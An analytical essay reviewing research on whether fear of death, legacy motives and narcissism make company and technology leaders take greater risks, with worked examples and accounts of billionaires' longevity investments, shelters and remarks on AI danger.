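Thoughts of death may also make people want admiration. In *Toward understanding the fame game*, Greenberg, Kosloff and colleagues (2010) found that reminders of death increased people's desire for fame in one study and their interest in having a star named after them in another. In a third, the reminder made people like abstract art more when they believed a celebrity had made it. Dohn, in a 2007 doctoral dissertation, did not find that reminders made people value fame more for themselves, although those who reported anxiety viewed information about celebrities more favourably.

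In *Leaving a legacy neutralizes negative effects of death anxiety on creativity*, Sligte, Nijstad and De Dreu (2013) expected thoughts of death to make people conform and so become less creative, unless a creative idea could outlast them. *Symbolic immortality* (Dolan, 2013) describes their test of this, a contest to name an iguana. Among people who had thought about death, those naming a long-lived iguana tended to suggest more creative names than those naming a short-lived one. In a second experiment, people who had thought about death were more creative when they believed that naming animals made others happy. In a third, participants suggested ways to improve the environment, and their ideas were more original if they expected other people to write essays about them. The researchers acknowledged that an expected audience may simply have made people try harder.

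Nobody in these experiments had to take a risk, since giving an iguana an unusual name is harmless. At most, the experiments suggest that a person who wants a legacy will try something original if other people value originality. An original design in engineering or medicine also has more unknown ways to fail, so originality there may be dangerous, but none of these researchers tested that inference.

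### Stewardship and glory

A steward wants something to survive, such as a forest, a university or humanity itself, while a person seeking glory wants to be known for achieving something great. Both may say they want to leave a legacy, and neither is necessarily selfless. Wade-Benzoni says in *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, that acting for future generations can be "a dramatic form of self-interest".

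Zha, Li and Zhang (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation*, measured the wish for lasting impact separately from the wish for a lasting reputation. They gave questionnaires to 505 people in China and let them donate part of a 10-yuan fee. Both wishes correlated with larger donations, at 0.28 for impact and 0.17 for reputation. People who felt that nature belonged to everyone also gave more, and only the wish for impact helped to explain that link. A survey can't establish cause, but these results suggest that researchers should not treat the two wishes as one. Zaval and colleagues combined them in a single score that covered both leaving a positive mark on society and caring what future generations think.

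An example shows why the difference matters for risk. Suppose an engineer is responsible for a city's ageing water system. She can repair it, which is certain to improve it slightly, or replace it with a radical new design that has a 10% chance of working brilliantly and a 90% chance of ruining the supply. The invented points below measure how much each outcome matters to her.

| If the engineer wants | Repair | New design works (10%) | New design fails (90%) | Average for new design |
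|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The water system to survive | +5 | +100 | −200 | −170 |
| Glory | +5 | +100 | −1 | +9.1 |

A steward repairs the water system because its failure would destroy what she cares about. An engineer who wants glory chooses the new design because success would make her famous and failure would barely hurt her reputation. People expect most daring projects to fail, and they soon forget the engineers. If she takes on ten such projects in ten cities, she has a 65% chance of at least one success, and that may be the one people remember. She doesn't consider the harm to the cities left without water when her projects fail.

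The calculation changes if a failure would leave nobody to remember her. Let R be the reputation she already has and p the chance that the new technology works. If she chooses the careful option, she ends up with R + 5. If she gambles and succeeds, she has R + 100, but if she fails she has nothing, because everyone is dead. She gambles only if

p × (R + 100) > R + 5

With an existing reputation of 20 points, she needs a chance of success above about 21%, so she now refuses the 10% gamble. With 200 points, she needs about 68%. But an engineer with no reputation needs only 5%, so she still accepts. Her average result rises slightly, from 9.1 points to 10, because nobody would be left to blame her if she failed.

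The risk of extinction therefore deters a glory seeker only to the extent that she has a reputation to lose, and an ambitious newcomer may have very little. Even the famous engineer would accept an almost one-in-three chance of killing everyone, because the calculation includes only her reputation. Most real people also care about their own lives and their families, which would make them more cautious.

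### Nobel's obituary and Bezos's companies

The Association for Psychological Science's article on Wade-Benzoni's experiments retells a popular story about Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite. In the story, Nobel's brother Ludwig died in 1888, and a newspaper confused the two men and published an obituary of Alfred that called him the "Tradesman of Death". Deeply troubled by how he would be remembered, Nobel used his fortune to create the Nobel Prizes.

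The evidence for this version is poor. The article doesn't name the newspaper or cite a source for the obituary, and it calls Ludwig the younger brother, though Ludwig was two years older. Nobel signed the will that established the prizes in 1895, seven years after his brother's death, and the article mentions no letter or diary in which he connected the two events. Even if the story is true, Nobel's concern for his name led him to give money away, not to make explosives safer. A leader who expects to repair a bad reputation through charity may feel less need to avoid causing harm.

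Semafor contrasts Carnegie, who thought it a disgrace to die rich, with some of today's richest people, who put less faith in charity. In May 2026, Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told CNBC that his companies' value to society would be "much, much larger than the good that I do with my charitable giving". Semafor noted that his tone had changed since his earlier pledges to give away most of his fortune. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, quickly agreed with Bezos.

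Bezos was comparing how business and charity benefit society, not how they make people remembered. The comparison gives anyone who would rather keep their shares a reason to do so. He may also be right, since a useful product can reach far more people than a donation. But a leader who believes this could easily conclude that slowing the company down for safety would do society more harm than any charity could make up for.

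## What do studies of company leaders show?

Studies of chief executives who lost a colleague or a parent while in office found that they mostly took fewer risks afterwards, the opposite of what critics of technology leaders would predict. Narcissistic chief executives tend to make bolder decisions, as do those who grew up near disasters that killed a moderate number of people. Neither narcissism nor exposure to disaster is an existential motive, though either may be related to one.

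### When a colleague dies

Chen, Crossland and Huang (2019), in *That Could Have Been Me*, reasoned that a company director's death would make the chief executive think about their own death, because people identify with others in similar roles. They matched 89 companies where a director had died with 89 where none had. The companies in each pair were similar in size, profitability, board size, and the ages of their directors and chief executive. The researchers then compared how the two groups' social responsibility ratings changed over up to four years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any trend the groups share.

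After a death, the rating rose by 0.37 points more than at the matched companies. That difference is 57% of the average rating, a large percentage because the average was only about 0.65 points. The increase was larger when the director had joined during the chief executive's tenure and when the death was sudden, as expected if thoughts of death were the cause, but only 12 of the 89 deaths were sudden. The rating counted only a company's good points, such as generous employee benefits, so a company could improve its score while doing more harm elsewhere.

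Chen and colleagues found that ratings for employee relations, diversity and product quality clearly improved, while those for community relations, human rights and the environment did not. The difference between the two sets of ratings was only borderline significant (p = 0.066). If the difference is real, leaders who have been thinking about death become kinder mainly to people connected with the company, who are a minority of the people a dangerous technology could harm. The study did not measure risk-taking.

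Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang (2017), in *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness*, came closer to measuring risk by counting how many companies a chief executive bought. An acquisition is a large and uncertain investment that also tends to raise the chief executive's pay and status. Terror management theory would therefore predict more acquisitions after a director's death, at least in a culture that admires wealth. Posttraumatic growth theory predicts fewer, because it holds that trauma leads people to rethink their priorities.

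The researchers examined 296 deaths of independent directors between 2002 and 2012 and found that chief executives made fewer acquisitions afterwards, especially large ones. Rice Business reports in *You Can't Take It With You* that the drop was steeper after sudden deaths. Chief executives who sat on another company's board also made fewer acquisitions at their own company after a director died at the other one, which makes boardroom disruption a less likely explanation. Supporters of terror management theory could reply that these executives found self-esteem elsewhere, perhaps in good works, but then the theory would fit the evidence whether acquisitions rose or fell.

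The COVID-19 pandemic reminded many chief executives of death at the same time. *How CEOs Respond to Mortality Salience During the COVID-19 Pandemic* covers 356 leaders of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. According to Bauer College of Business's *Shaping CEOs' Responses* (2021), the researchers compared the number of new deaths in the United States with the language of company earnings calls between 11 March and 31 May 2020. When more people were dying, chief executives' language showed more concern for others and less for themselves. Companies with more self-focused leaders were less likely to donate to their communities.

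This study doesn't report whether risk-taking rose or fell, and it had no comparison group of executives unaffected by the pandemic. While deaths were rising, companies were also laying off workers, and the public expected company leaders to sound compassionate. Earnings calls are public and meant for investors, so a change of language may show only that executives knew what they were expected to say. Tony Kong, one of the researchers, was less sceptical and told Morelli (2021), in *Business Researchers Find CEOs Have Big Hearts During the Pandemic*, that the chief executives had "demonstrated their self-transcendence".

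### When a parent dies

*Life is Too Short?* (Liu, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on risk. It studied fund managers and chief executives who had lost a parent, comparing 304 American investment funds run by bereaved managers with similar funds, and 295 large companies run by bereaved chief executives with similar companies. Risk-taking fell among both the bereaved managers and the bereaved chief executives.

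A fund manager takes a risk by investing differently from other managers, because the fund can then do much better or much worse than theirs. Before the death, about 81.5% of the average bereaved manager's portfolio differed from that of comparable funds. After the death, that figure fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The managers also moved money from smaller companies into larger ones, which are usually safer.

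Bereaved chief executives bought fewer companies and spent less on buildings and equipment. Spending on buildings and equipment started at 6.7% of the company's assets and fell by about one percentage point relative to the comparison group in the year after the death. Three years after the death, the relative fall was 1.45 points, but the researchers had data for only 144 bereavements. Those 144 companies had been spending more than their comparison group before the death and ended up spending about the same, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

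Liu and colleagues tested several other explanations. Settling a parent's affairs might distract a manager, but it seldom takes three years, and only 18% of the deaths in the fund sample led to the sale of a parent's property. An inheritance might make a manager less interested in bonuses, but the effect was no larger when the parent had owned more valuable housing. The effect was also no larger among managers with young children, who had the most reason to spend more time at home. Chief executives gave interviews and held calls with investors as often as before. The researchers concluded that bereavement makes people anxious and that anxious people avoid uncertainty. Unexpected deaths had larger effects, which is consistent with this explanation.

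However, grief could make a person anxious and cautious without making them fear their own death, and nobody in the study answered a questionnaire about death. *Till Death (or Divorce) Do Us Part* (2020) found that fund managers who had lost a parent in childhood took less risk as adults, but so did those whose parents had divorced. The effect was stronger after parental deaths, particularly unexpected ones, but a general sense of insecurity could explain much of the pattern.

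The effects may not last either. Chief executives' forecasts of their companies' results become biased after a colleague dies, but the bias fades in about a year, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *How grief at work impacts CEOs (and their management forecasts)*. The fall in investment after a parent's death seems to last longer.

These results count against the simple idea that a leader who is reminded of death will gamble. But a leader can spend less without being more careful with a technology. A chief executive who cuts investment may cancel a dangerous new plant or delay replacing a worn-out safety valve, and both would count as taking less risk. None of the studies recorded whether bereaved leaders rushed products through testing, as an impatient leader probably would.

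### Disasters in childhood

Coming close to death early in life might have a more lasting effect. In *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017) studied 1,508 American-born chief executives who ran large and medium-sized listed companies between 1992 and 2012. They counted the people killed by floods, earthquakes, hurricanes and other natural disasters in each executive's county of birth when the executive was between 5 and 15 years old, then divided that number by the county's population.

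The executives fell into three groups: those who had lived through no fatal disaster, the tenth exposed to the highest disaster death rates ("extreme" exposure), and everyone else ("moderate" exposure). The table compares the extreme and moderate groups with the unexposed group, after adjusting for the company, the year, and the executive's state and year of birth.

| Exposure to fatal disasters | Debt as a share of assets | Cash as a share of assets | Acquisitions |
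|---|---:|---:|---|
| Moderate | 3.3 points higher | 1.2 points lower | More |
| Extreme | 3.5 points lower | 2.2 points higher | Fewer |

A company with more debt and less cash is more likely to fail if business turns bad, so executives with moderate exposure ran riskier companies and those with extreme exposure ran safer ones. The differences are considerable given that the average company's debt was about 25% of its assets. Companies led by moderately exposed executives were also more likely to go bankrupt, and their share prices reacted worse to acquisition announcements.

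Bernile and colleagues suggest that a child who lives through a disaster with few deaths learns that danger is survivable, while a child who sees many people die learns how bad the worst outcome can be. About two-thirds of the executives had lived through a fatal disaster, mostly a moderate one. If the researchers had grouped them all together, they would have found that exposure went with about two points more debt and concluded that disasters make people bold, missing the difference between moderate and severe disasters.

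The researchers inferred exposure from place of birth, so they couldn't be sure that a child was still living in the county when the disaster struck. To check, they assigned each executive a random county, and the effect disappeared. They also got similar results when they kept only executives who had received their Social Security number in the state of their birth, usually as teenagers. The sample is a harder problem, because they could find reliable birth details for only 2,102 of the 6,804 chief executives in their database, and the companies in the final sample were much larger than average. Small, young companies, where a leader usually has more discretion, are therefore underrepresented.

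*What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), by the same researchers, uses Apple as an illustration. The company had no long-term debt for most of Steve Jobs's time as chief executive, and more people had died in disasters in San Francisco during his childhood than in Mobile, Tim Cook's birthplace, during Cook's. But few people would call Jobs cautious, since he staked the company on new products. A leader can be conservative about borrowing and still take risks with technology, and critics worry about the risks with technology.

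### Age and career horizon

Older executives are closer to both death and retirement, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two by comparing executives of different ages. Approaching retirement shortens their career horizon, the time they expect to remain in charge. An executive who will retire in three years has little to gain from a ten-year project, because a successor will get the credit and the bonus. Croci and Signori note a long debate over whether managers sacrifice long-term value for short-term gains, and a short career horizon is one reason they might.

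Career horizon and fear of death can have opposite effects on risk-taking. Suppose two chief executives are 62, and one will retire at 65 while the other, who founded her company, means to run it until she dies. The first has good reason to avoid a large gamble on a drug that slows ageing, since any payoff would mostly benefit later managers. The second may take the gamble because she feels she has no time to lose. If a study grouped them by age, the two reactions could cancel out.

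The bereavement studies avoid the problem by controlling for age. Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues matched bereaved leaders with others of similar age, and Bernile and colleagues adjusted for it. That makes their comparisons fairer, but the studies therefore can't show whether leaders become bolder as they near the end of their lives. To find out, researchers would need to compare executives of the same age and with the same retirement plans but different life expectancies, perhaps because of illness or family history.

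### Narcissism and an audience

Narcissism is the closest trait to the legacy motive that researchers have measured in large numbers of executives. They did not measure the legacy motive itself in these studies. *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007) describes highly narcissistic chief executives as having "very inflated self-views" and constantly needing others to confirm those views.

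Few chief executives would fill in a personality questionnaire, so Chatterjee and Hambrick (2007), in *It's All about Me*, looked for signs of narcissism in public documents. They recorded how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report and how prominently press releases featured the chief executive. They also counted words such as "I" and "me" in interviews, and divided the chief executive's pay by that of the second-best-paid executive. They took high scores on these measures together as a sign of narcissism.

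They applied this method to 111 leaders of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. According to the American Management Association, companies with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more often, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme highs and lows in performance than others in the industry. On average, they performed neither better nor worse, so their leaders seem to have taken more risk without earning a higher return.

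Gerstner, König and colleagues (2013), in *CEO Narcissism, Audience Engagement, and Organizational Adoption of Technological Discontinuities*, studied how the leaders of large drug companies responded to biotechnology, which threatened to displace the companies' established methods between 1980 and 2008. The researchers compared how heavily the companies invested in biotechnology, for example by buying biotechnology firms, and took account of how much attention the subject was attracting. According to a Harvard Business Review summary, highly narcissistic chief executives were nearly three times as likely as the least narcissistic ones to take bold steps when media interest was high, but were no bolder than others when it was low. The researchers published a correction in 2015 because some of their statistical models included redundant variables, but the test results did not change.

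The narcissistic executives apparently wanted an audience, which helps to distinguish a wish for admiration from a wish to be remembered. Someone who cared only about posterity could have invested in biotechnology while journalists were ignoring it, since historians might give even more credit to a pioneer whom nobody noticed at the time. A leader who wants an audience might be most reckless with a technology that attracts a lot of attention, as AI does now, and might lose interest in work that attracts none, such as routine safety testing.

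Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, predicted that media praise would greatly embolden narcissistic chief executives, while their companies' actual results would affect them little. In the driving experiments on terror management theory, however, praise removed the extra recklessness caused by reminders of death. If both ideas are right, praise reduces risk-taking in people who take risks to ward off thoughts of death and increases it in narcissists, so researchers could use praise to tell the two apart.

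### How one person's personality reaches the board

Narcissistic leaders still have to get risky plans approved. Tuggle, Borgholthaus and colleagues studied transcripts of board meetings at 88 American companies with 197 chief executives between 1994 and 2015. They scored narcissism from photographs, press releases and pay, then used software to judge whether the board discussed risk in positive or negative language (Dolan, 2024, *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking*). Boards with narcissistic chief executives discussed risk more positively, and their companies then put more money into risky strategies. The link was stronger when the chief executive also chaired the board.

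Berger (2024), in *Narcissistic executives often take riskier moves*, lists some ways the researchers think this works. A chair chooses which experts to consult and sets the agenda, including how long the board spends on possible losses. Over time, a chief executive can fill the board with admirers. These explanations are plausible, but a positive tone may also mean that the proposals were good. The 88 companies came from a pool of more than 1,900, so they may not be typical.

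Boards can also restrain such a leader. Tilburg University describes research which found that banks with narcissistic chief executives invested more in high-risk derivatives before the 2008 financial crisis. Share options that rewarded risk strengthened the effect, while experienced, independent directors weakened it. The banks that had taken these risks, which could damage a whole economy, were slower to recover from the crisis.

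### Why a large photograph is not a legacy motive

The narcissism score is an indirect measure even of narcissism. Public relations staff may choose the photograph, and a large pay gap may mean that the company has a weak board or no strong second-in-command. Founders are especially hard to score because one who draws a salary of one dollar and owns a fifth of the company would score low on the pay measures. Other studies have used different measures. *Personality and Perception* (Rajabalizadeh, 2025) used the size of chief executives' signatures on the annual reports of Iranian companies, and *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* (Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, 2024) used LinkedIn profiles.

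Even an accurate score would not measure the desire for a legacy, because all of these signs concern attention and status in the present, and a legacy exists mainly after death. A modest engineer who wants her bridge to stand for 300 years would score low, as would a donor who lives quietly and leaves a fortune to a university that will bear his name. A vain executive who wants only immediate publicity would score high. The desires for attention and for a legacy probably overlap in people who seek glory, but the studies can't show by how much.

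Investment in social responsibility doesn't distinguish the two motives either. *How Institutional Context Affects Narcissistic CEOs' CSR Activities* (2025) notes earlier findings that narcissistic chief executives also invest in it, though the results are mixed. A company's social responsibility rating could therefore rise because its leader has been thinking about death or because its leader enjoys being admired.

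### Were they bold to begin with?

Liu and colleagues point out that a company planning aggressive investments may look for a chief executive who likes risk, in which case the plan led to the appointment, not the reverse. The bereavement studies mostly avoid this problem, because a death is unlikely to be related to why the company hired its leader. It is a problem for the narcissism studies, because a company that wants bold action may well choose a narcissist. Bernile and colleagues found that when a company replaced its chief executive, its policies moved in the direction that the newcomer's childhood would predict, but they accept that boards may have chosen those people because the boards already wanted more or less risk.

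Selection is an even bigger problem with very rich founders, because the public notices founders only after they succeed and nobody asks those who fail about death. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 founders are cautious and 100 are bold, and that most of the bold ones fail. If one in 300 cautious founders and one in ten bold founders become billionaires, there will be three cautious billionaires and ten bold ones. More than three-quarters of the billionaires will then be risk-takers, compared with a tenth of all the founders, even though fear of death played no part.

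Wealth can create a misleading link between risk-taking and existential motives. A billionaire can pay for research on ageing that a poor person with the same fear of death can't afford. Confidence may strengthen the link, because someone who believed that an improbable company would succeed may also believe that science will defeat death in time. A survey of billionaires could therefore find that those who want to live for centuries also take the biggest risks, even if neither trait caused the other.

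Of the studies described here, only Chatterjee and Hambrick's first one sampled technology companies alone, and its data end in 2004, before the current AI companies existed. All the studies of bereaved chief executives concern listed companies, whose boards can usually overrule or dismiss the chief executive. The most useful evidence would come from founders who controlled their companies and learned that they were seriously ill, because researchers could compare the same person's decisions before and after the diagnosis. That comparison would remove the effect of lifelong boldness but not the effects of the illness itself, which might leave a founder too tired to run the company in the same way.

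## What have technology leaders said and done about their own deaths?

Peter Thiel and Larry Ellison have openly objected to death, and Sam Altman put about a third of his available money into a company that hopes to delay it. Dario Amodei talks more about patients who die waiting for a cure, while Elon Musk thinks very long lives would harm society. Their words and spending are good evidence that some technology leaders want longer lives, but weak evidence of how much danger to other people those leaders would accept to get them.

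### Thiel and Ellison

Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, wrote in a 2009 essay that he stood against "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". *Billionaire Peter Thiel says he's signed up to be cryogenically preserved* (Mollman, 2023) collects his later remarks. In 2014, Thiel said that people can accept death, deny it or fight it, and that he preferred to fight. That year he also said he was taking human growth hormone as part of an effort to live to 120. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, made one of its earliest investments in Halcyon Molecular, a company that hoped to defeat ageing with the help of genome sequencing but went bankrupt in 2012.

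Thiel has signed up for cryonics too, but he told the journalist Bari Weiss in 2023 that he thinks of it "more as an ideological statement" and doesn't necessarily expect it to work. When Weiss asked whether he had signed up anyone he loved, he replied that he wasn't convinced it worked. By his own account, he signed up to express a belief about what society ought to attempt, so the contract is poor evidence of personal fear. This belief also has a religious side. Philosophy for Life's *On Peter Thiel, radical life extension, and the state* quotes him telling the theologian N. T. Wright that death is evil and that nobody should accept it, a view a person can hold without being unusually afraid to die.

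In June 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) quotes the exchange. Thiel hesitated and said the question contained many others, but when Douthat asked whether the human race should survive, he said yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He was less enthusiastic about mind uploading and said, "I'd rather have my body."

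Critics disagree about what that hesitation means. Torres thinks Thiel wants a new, immortal species to take over the world. The Nation (2025) describes a plutocrat who wants to secede from society and from the species, while Commonweal attributes the hesitation to an unusually zealous faith in progress. A pause of a few seconds can't show which of them is right. His remark about his body is more informative, because a man who wants to keep his body has a selfish reason to avoid any catastrophe that would destroy it.

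Ellison, who founded the software company Oracle, told his biographer that death "has never made any sense to me". According to VnExpress' *Billionaires vs. time*, he became interested in longevity research when his adoptive mother died while he was in college. The Ellison Medical Foundation, which he set up in 1997, gave $430 million to research on ageing before it stopped making new grants in 2013. Sixteen years of grants suggest a lasting interest, but they ended when Ellison was in his late sixties, when someone driven mainly by fear of death might have been expected to give more. He has since supported cancer research, and VnExpress reports that he hopes to advance longevity research with AI and regards this as his greatest legacy. If so, the project could serve his wish to be remembered as well as his wish to live longer.

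### Money for longer lives

Bryan Johnson, who made his fortune in online payments, spends millions of dollars a year trying to reverse his ageing. Genetic Literacy Project's *The tech billionaires behind the immortality movement* (2026) calls this a "monomaniacal pursuit of eternal life". Few people have shown a stronger desire for literal immortality, but Johnson's example does little to support the critics' case, because he takes the experimental treatments himself and doesn't impose their risks on anybody else.

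Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has more influence over other people's safety. In 2021 he invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, a company that aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan. Retro announced the money in 2022 without naming the investor, and MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that all of it came from Altman. Prakash (2023), in *The tech mogul who gave the world ChatGPT is investing $180 million*, reports that he also put $375 million into Helion Energy, which is trying to produce power by nuclear fusion. Altman said that the two investments took "all my liquid net worth". Retro's share was therefore

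180 / (180 + 375) = 32%

of the money he could readily spend, though not of everything he owned.

This is stronger evidence than most of what leaders have said about death. The sum was large for Altman, and he gained no publicity from it while his name was secret. But he put twice as much into fusion, which won't extend his life, so a taste for ambitious technology could explain both investments. He also knew Retro's co-founder Joe Betts-LaCroix, who had been a part-time partner at Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman once ran.

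Altman's habits also suggest that he wants to stay healthy. He exercises and takes metformin, a diabetes drug that some people hope will slow ageing. BBC Science Focus' *Why billionaires could reverse ageing for everyone* adds that he fasts for 15 hours a day. He has also signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading. His health habits take little effort, and many people with only an ordinary fear of death also diet or take unproven supplements.

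People may also invest in longevity companies for profit. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Retro was raising $1 billion to test three drugs, including a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Altman was contributing again, but the Italian financier Sandro Salsano led the round. A successful Alzheimer's drug could make a great deal of money, so someone could invest without thinking about their own death at all.

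Other companies have raised comparable sums. Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase co-founded NewLimit, which Marcus reports has raised more than $200 million, some of it from Thiel's Founders Fund. Altos Labs has raised $3 billion, and Jeff Bezos is reportedly among its backers. The reports don't give Bezos's share, but the whole $3 billion would be 1.5% of a $200 billion fortune. An investment of that size would be enormous for the researchers but would reveal very little about how badly the investor wanted to live.

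A personal motive is even harder to infer when the money isn't the leader's own. Calico, another company that studies ageing, has backing from Google's parent company, Alphabet, whose money belongs to its shareholders. The Saudi government has said it will spend $1 billion a year on finding ways to slow ageing. Research on ageing can evidently attract large sums without depending on one rich person's fear of death.

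### The 440 "moonshot billionaires"

The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted 440 "moonshot billionaires", who put substantial money, expertise and time into ambitious ventures that may well fail. They make up 13.3% of the world's billionaires and together hold $5.6 trillion.

The economist Joel Mokyr, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025, said research that might double life expectancy is easy to fund because some billionaires seem to want to live forever and can afford to lose the money (Gioino, 2026, *'Some of today's billionaires seemingly want to live forever'*).

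UBS's 440 billionaires include investors in AI, energy, robotics, space, finance, food and new materials, as well as longevity and biotechnology. AI accounts for nearly 40% of the group's wealth. Someone who had invested only in fusion could be one of the 440, so the headline could give the wrong impression that all of them are trying to live forever.

Mokyr's second reason doesn't require any fear of death, but it applies only to the very richest billionaires, a smaller group than he implies. He said that for some billionaires, spending $2 billion on one research project "is nothing". The average fortune in UBS's group is about $12.7 billion, so $2 billion would be 16% of it. For the 110 members in Greater China, who average about $6.4 billion each, it would be almost a third.

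Longevity research also may not be as easy to fund as Mokyr suggests. BBC Science Focus argues that rich people buy strange treatments for themselves while serious research on ageing goes unfunded. Marcus describes Mitrix Bio, a Californian longevity company that has only $4 million, none of it from technology billionaires. If many billionaires were desperate to avoid death, they would have good reason to back more of these companies, since no one knows which approach will work. But they may just doubt Mitrix's approach.

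UBS also surveyed 111 of its billionaire clients, nearly three-quarters of whom planned to put more money into moonshots over the next 15 years. Their most common reasons were long-term value, support for innovation, lasting impact for future generations, and the chance to solve major social or environmental problems. A longer life for themselves was not among them. This fits a legacy motive better than a desire for literal immortality, but the question covered every kind of moonshot, and few people would tell their bank that they feared death. In the foreword to UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2026* (2026), the executive Benjamin Cavalli writes that many of these clients want to "create a legacy with lasting impact". UBS labels the report as marketing, and a bank that helps rich families pass on their fortunes has an obvious reason to talk about legacies.

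In UBS's *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2025*, 44% of 87 billionaires expected to live significantly longer than they had expected ten years earlier, and another 37% slightly longer. Among those who expected a longer life, 58% planned to review their wills and trusts regularly, and 42% had made or planned longer-term investments. One Asian billionaire said that a longer life meant "preserving capital carefully". This fits Becker's argument that very long-lived people would have more to lose, but the survey covered only wealth, not other people's safety.

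### Deaths caused by delay

A leader may want medical progress to go faster because other people are dying. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave this reason for his urgency to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in July 2025. According to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025), Amodei's father died in 2006 after a long illness, and within three or four years the cure rate for the disease had risen from 50% to about 95%. Amodei said whoever found the cure could have saved even more people by finding it a few years sooner.

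Suppose that 1,000 people a year develop the disease. Raising the cure rate from 50% to 95% would save 450 of them a year, so having the better treatment three years earlier would save 1,350. If a hasty trial kills ten patients, their families know whom to blame, but nobody can identify the 1,350 people who would have lived if the researchers had worked faster, so a cautious official may worry too much about the ten deaths.

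The calculation must also include the people whom haste might kill. If the faster route carried a 1% chance of an accident that killed 200,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 2,000, more than the 1,350 lives saved. The calculation also holds only if the benefits depend on the thing being delayed. Waiting six months to release a new chatbot might not delay any cure, especially if medical researchers could use the chatbot in the meantime.

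Amodei used his father's death to argue for both speed and caution. He said he wanted everyone to have AI's benefits as soon as possible, and that he warned about its dangers because he understood what was at stake. He was angry with people who called him a "doomer" and with those who cheered for acceleration without, in his view, caring about the people it would help. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, places the investor Marc Andreessen, who published a "techno-optimist manifesto" in 2023, near the centre of the accelerationist movement. Amodei and the accelerationists agree that technology could do enormous good but disagree about how dangerous it is.

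Some evidence supports Amodei's account of his own motives. People who had known him for years told Kantrowitz that his father's illness affected him greatly. Amodei also says he moved from physics into biology around the time his father died, long before he had an AI company to promote, and turned to AI because biology seemed too complex for humans alone. But he was defending himself against critics when he told this story, and it makes his company's product sound medically necessary.

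Kantrowitz asked Amodei whether his desire for impact might be leading him to speed up the technology and underrate the chance of losing control of it. Amodei replied that he had warned about the dangers more than anyone else in the industry. He said he would call for a major slowdown if models became much more powerful and methods of controlling them did not improve, but added that other companies and countries would not stop if one company did. Competition would therefore give him a reason to continue even if his father had never been ill.

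Concern about other people's deaths and fear of one's own can motivate the same investment, but they should lead to different priorities. A leader concerned about others would have reason to fund a cure for a childhood disease that could never kill him. A leader who feared his own death would care more about diseases of his own age group and about whether a treatment would arrive in time. Amodei spoke of patients like his father. Altman's investment in Retro could serve both motives, since a treatment that adds ten healthy years would help him and millions of strangers.

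### Musk's objection to very long lives

Musk thinks scientists will probably find ways to extend life and may even reverse ageing. But he said at Davos in January 2026 that very long lives might cause "an ossification of society" (TechSpot). He had argued earlier that leadership would never change because leaders would never die (Fortune, 2026). He has also said he would rather be dead than live to 100 with dementia or as a burden to society.

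Musk's objection applies to companies as well as governments. A founder with a controlling share who lived to 150 could run a company for more than a century, with no successor to reverse a bad decision. Longer lives could give some leaders more freedom to run their companies as they choose, whether or not they feared death.

Musk's words are no better evidence of his private feelings than Thiel's are of his. But if he means them, his example shows that a leader can take on ambitious and dangerous projects without wanting literal immortality, since he has built rockets and AI systems without making a longer life his public cause. The desire for literal immortality may still affect other leaders, and Musk himself could want symbolic immortality. At Davos he joked that he would like to die on Mars, "but not on impact", though a joke is hardly evidence of a legacy motive.

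### Shelters and stockpiles

Some rich people prepare for a disaster that might kill them long before old age. Harrison Dupré's *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* repeats a list of his preparations that Altman gave The New Yorker in 2016, which included guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California. Thiel has a New Zealand passport and a large property there. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has an underground space of about 5,000 square feet at his Hawaii estate and has called it a "little shelter". Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, reportedly told colleagues that they would build a bunker before releasing AI with human-level general intelligence.

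Harrison Dupré presents Altman's supplies as protection against a disaster caused by AI, but they also included potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine and would be more useful after a nuclear accident than against a hostile AI. The supplies are cheap for someone as rich as Altman, and many people with ordinary incomes keep food and water for emergencies. They show that he took the possibility of disaster seriously, as a safety campaigner might.

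A shelter could still affect how much risk its owner is willing to impose on others. Suppose an executive would accept at most a 1% chance of her own death in return for a new technology. If a catastrophe would certainly kill her, her risk cut-off, the highest probability of catastrophe at which she would still go ahead, is also 1%. If she believes that a shelter would save her in a fraction s of catastrophes, the cut-off becomes

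1% / (1 − s)

If an executive expects her shelter to work half the time, her cut-off rises from 1% to 2%. If she expects it to work nine times out of ten, her cut-off rises to 10%. At 10%, she is in no more danger than before, but everyone without a shelter is in ten times as much. Her cut-off would not rise so far if she also cared about other people's deaths.

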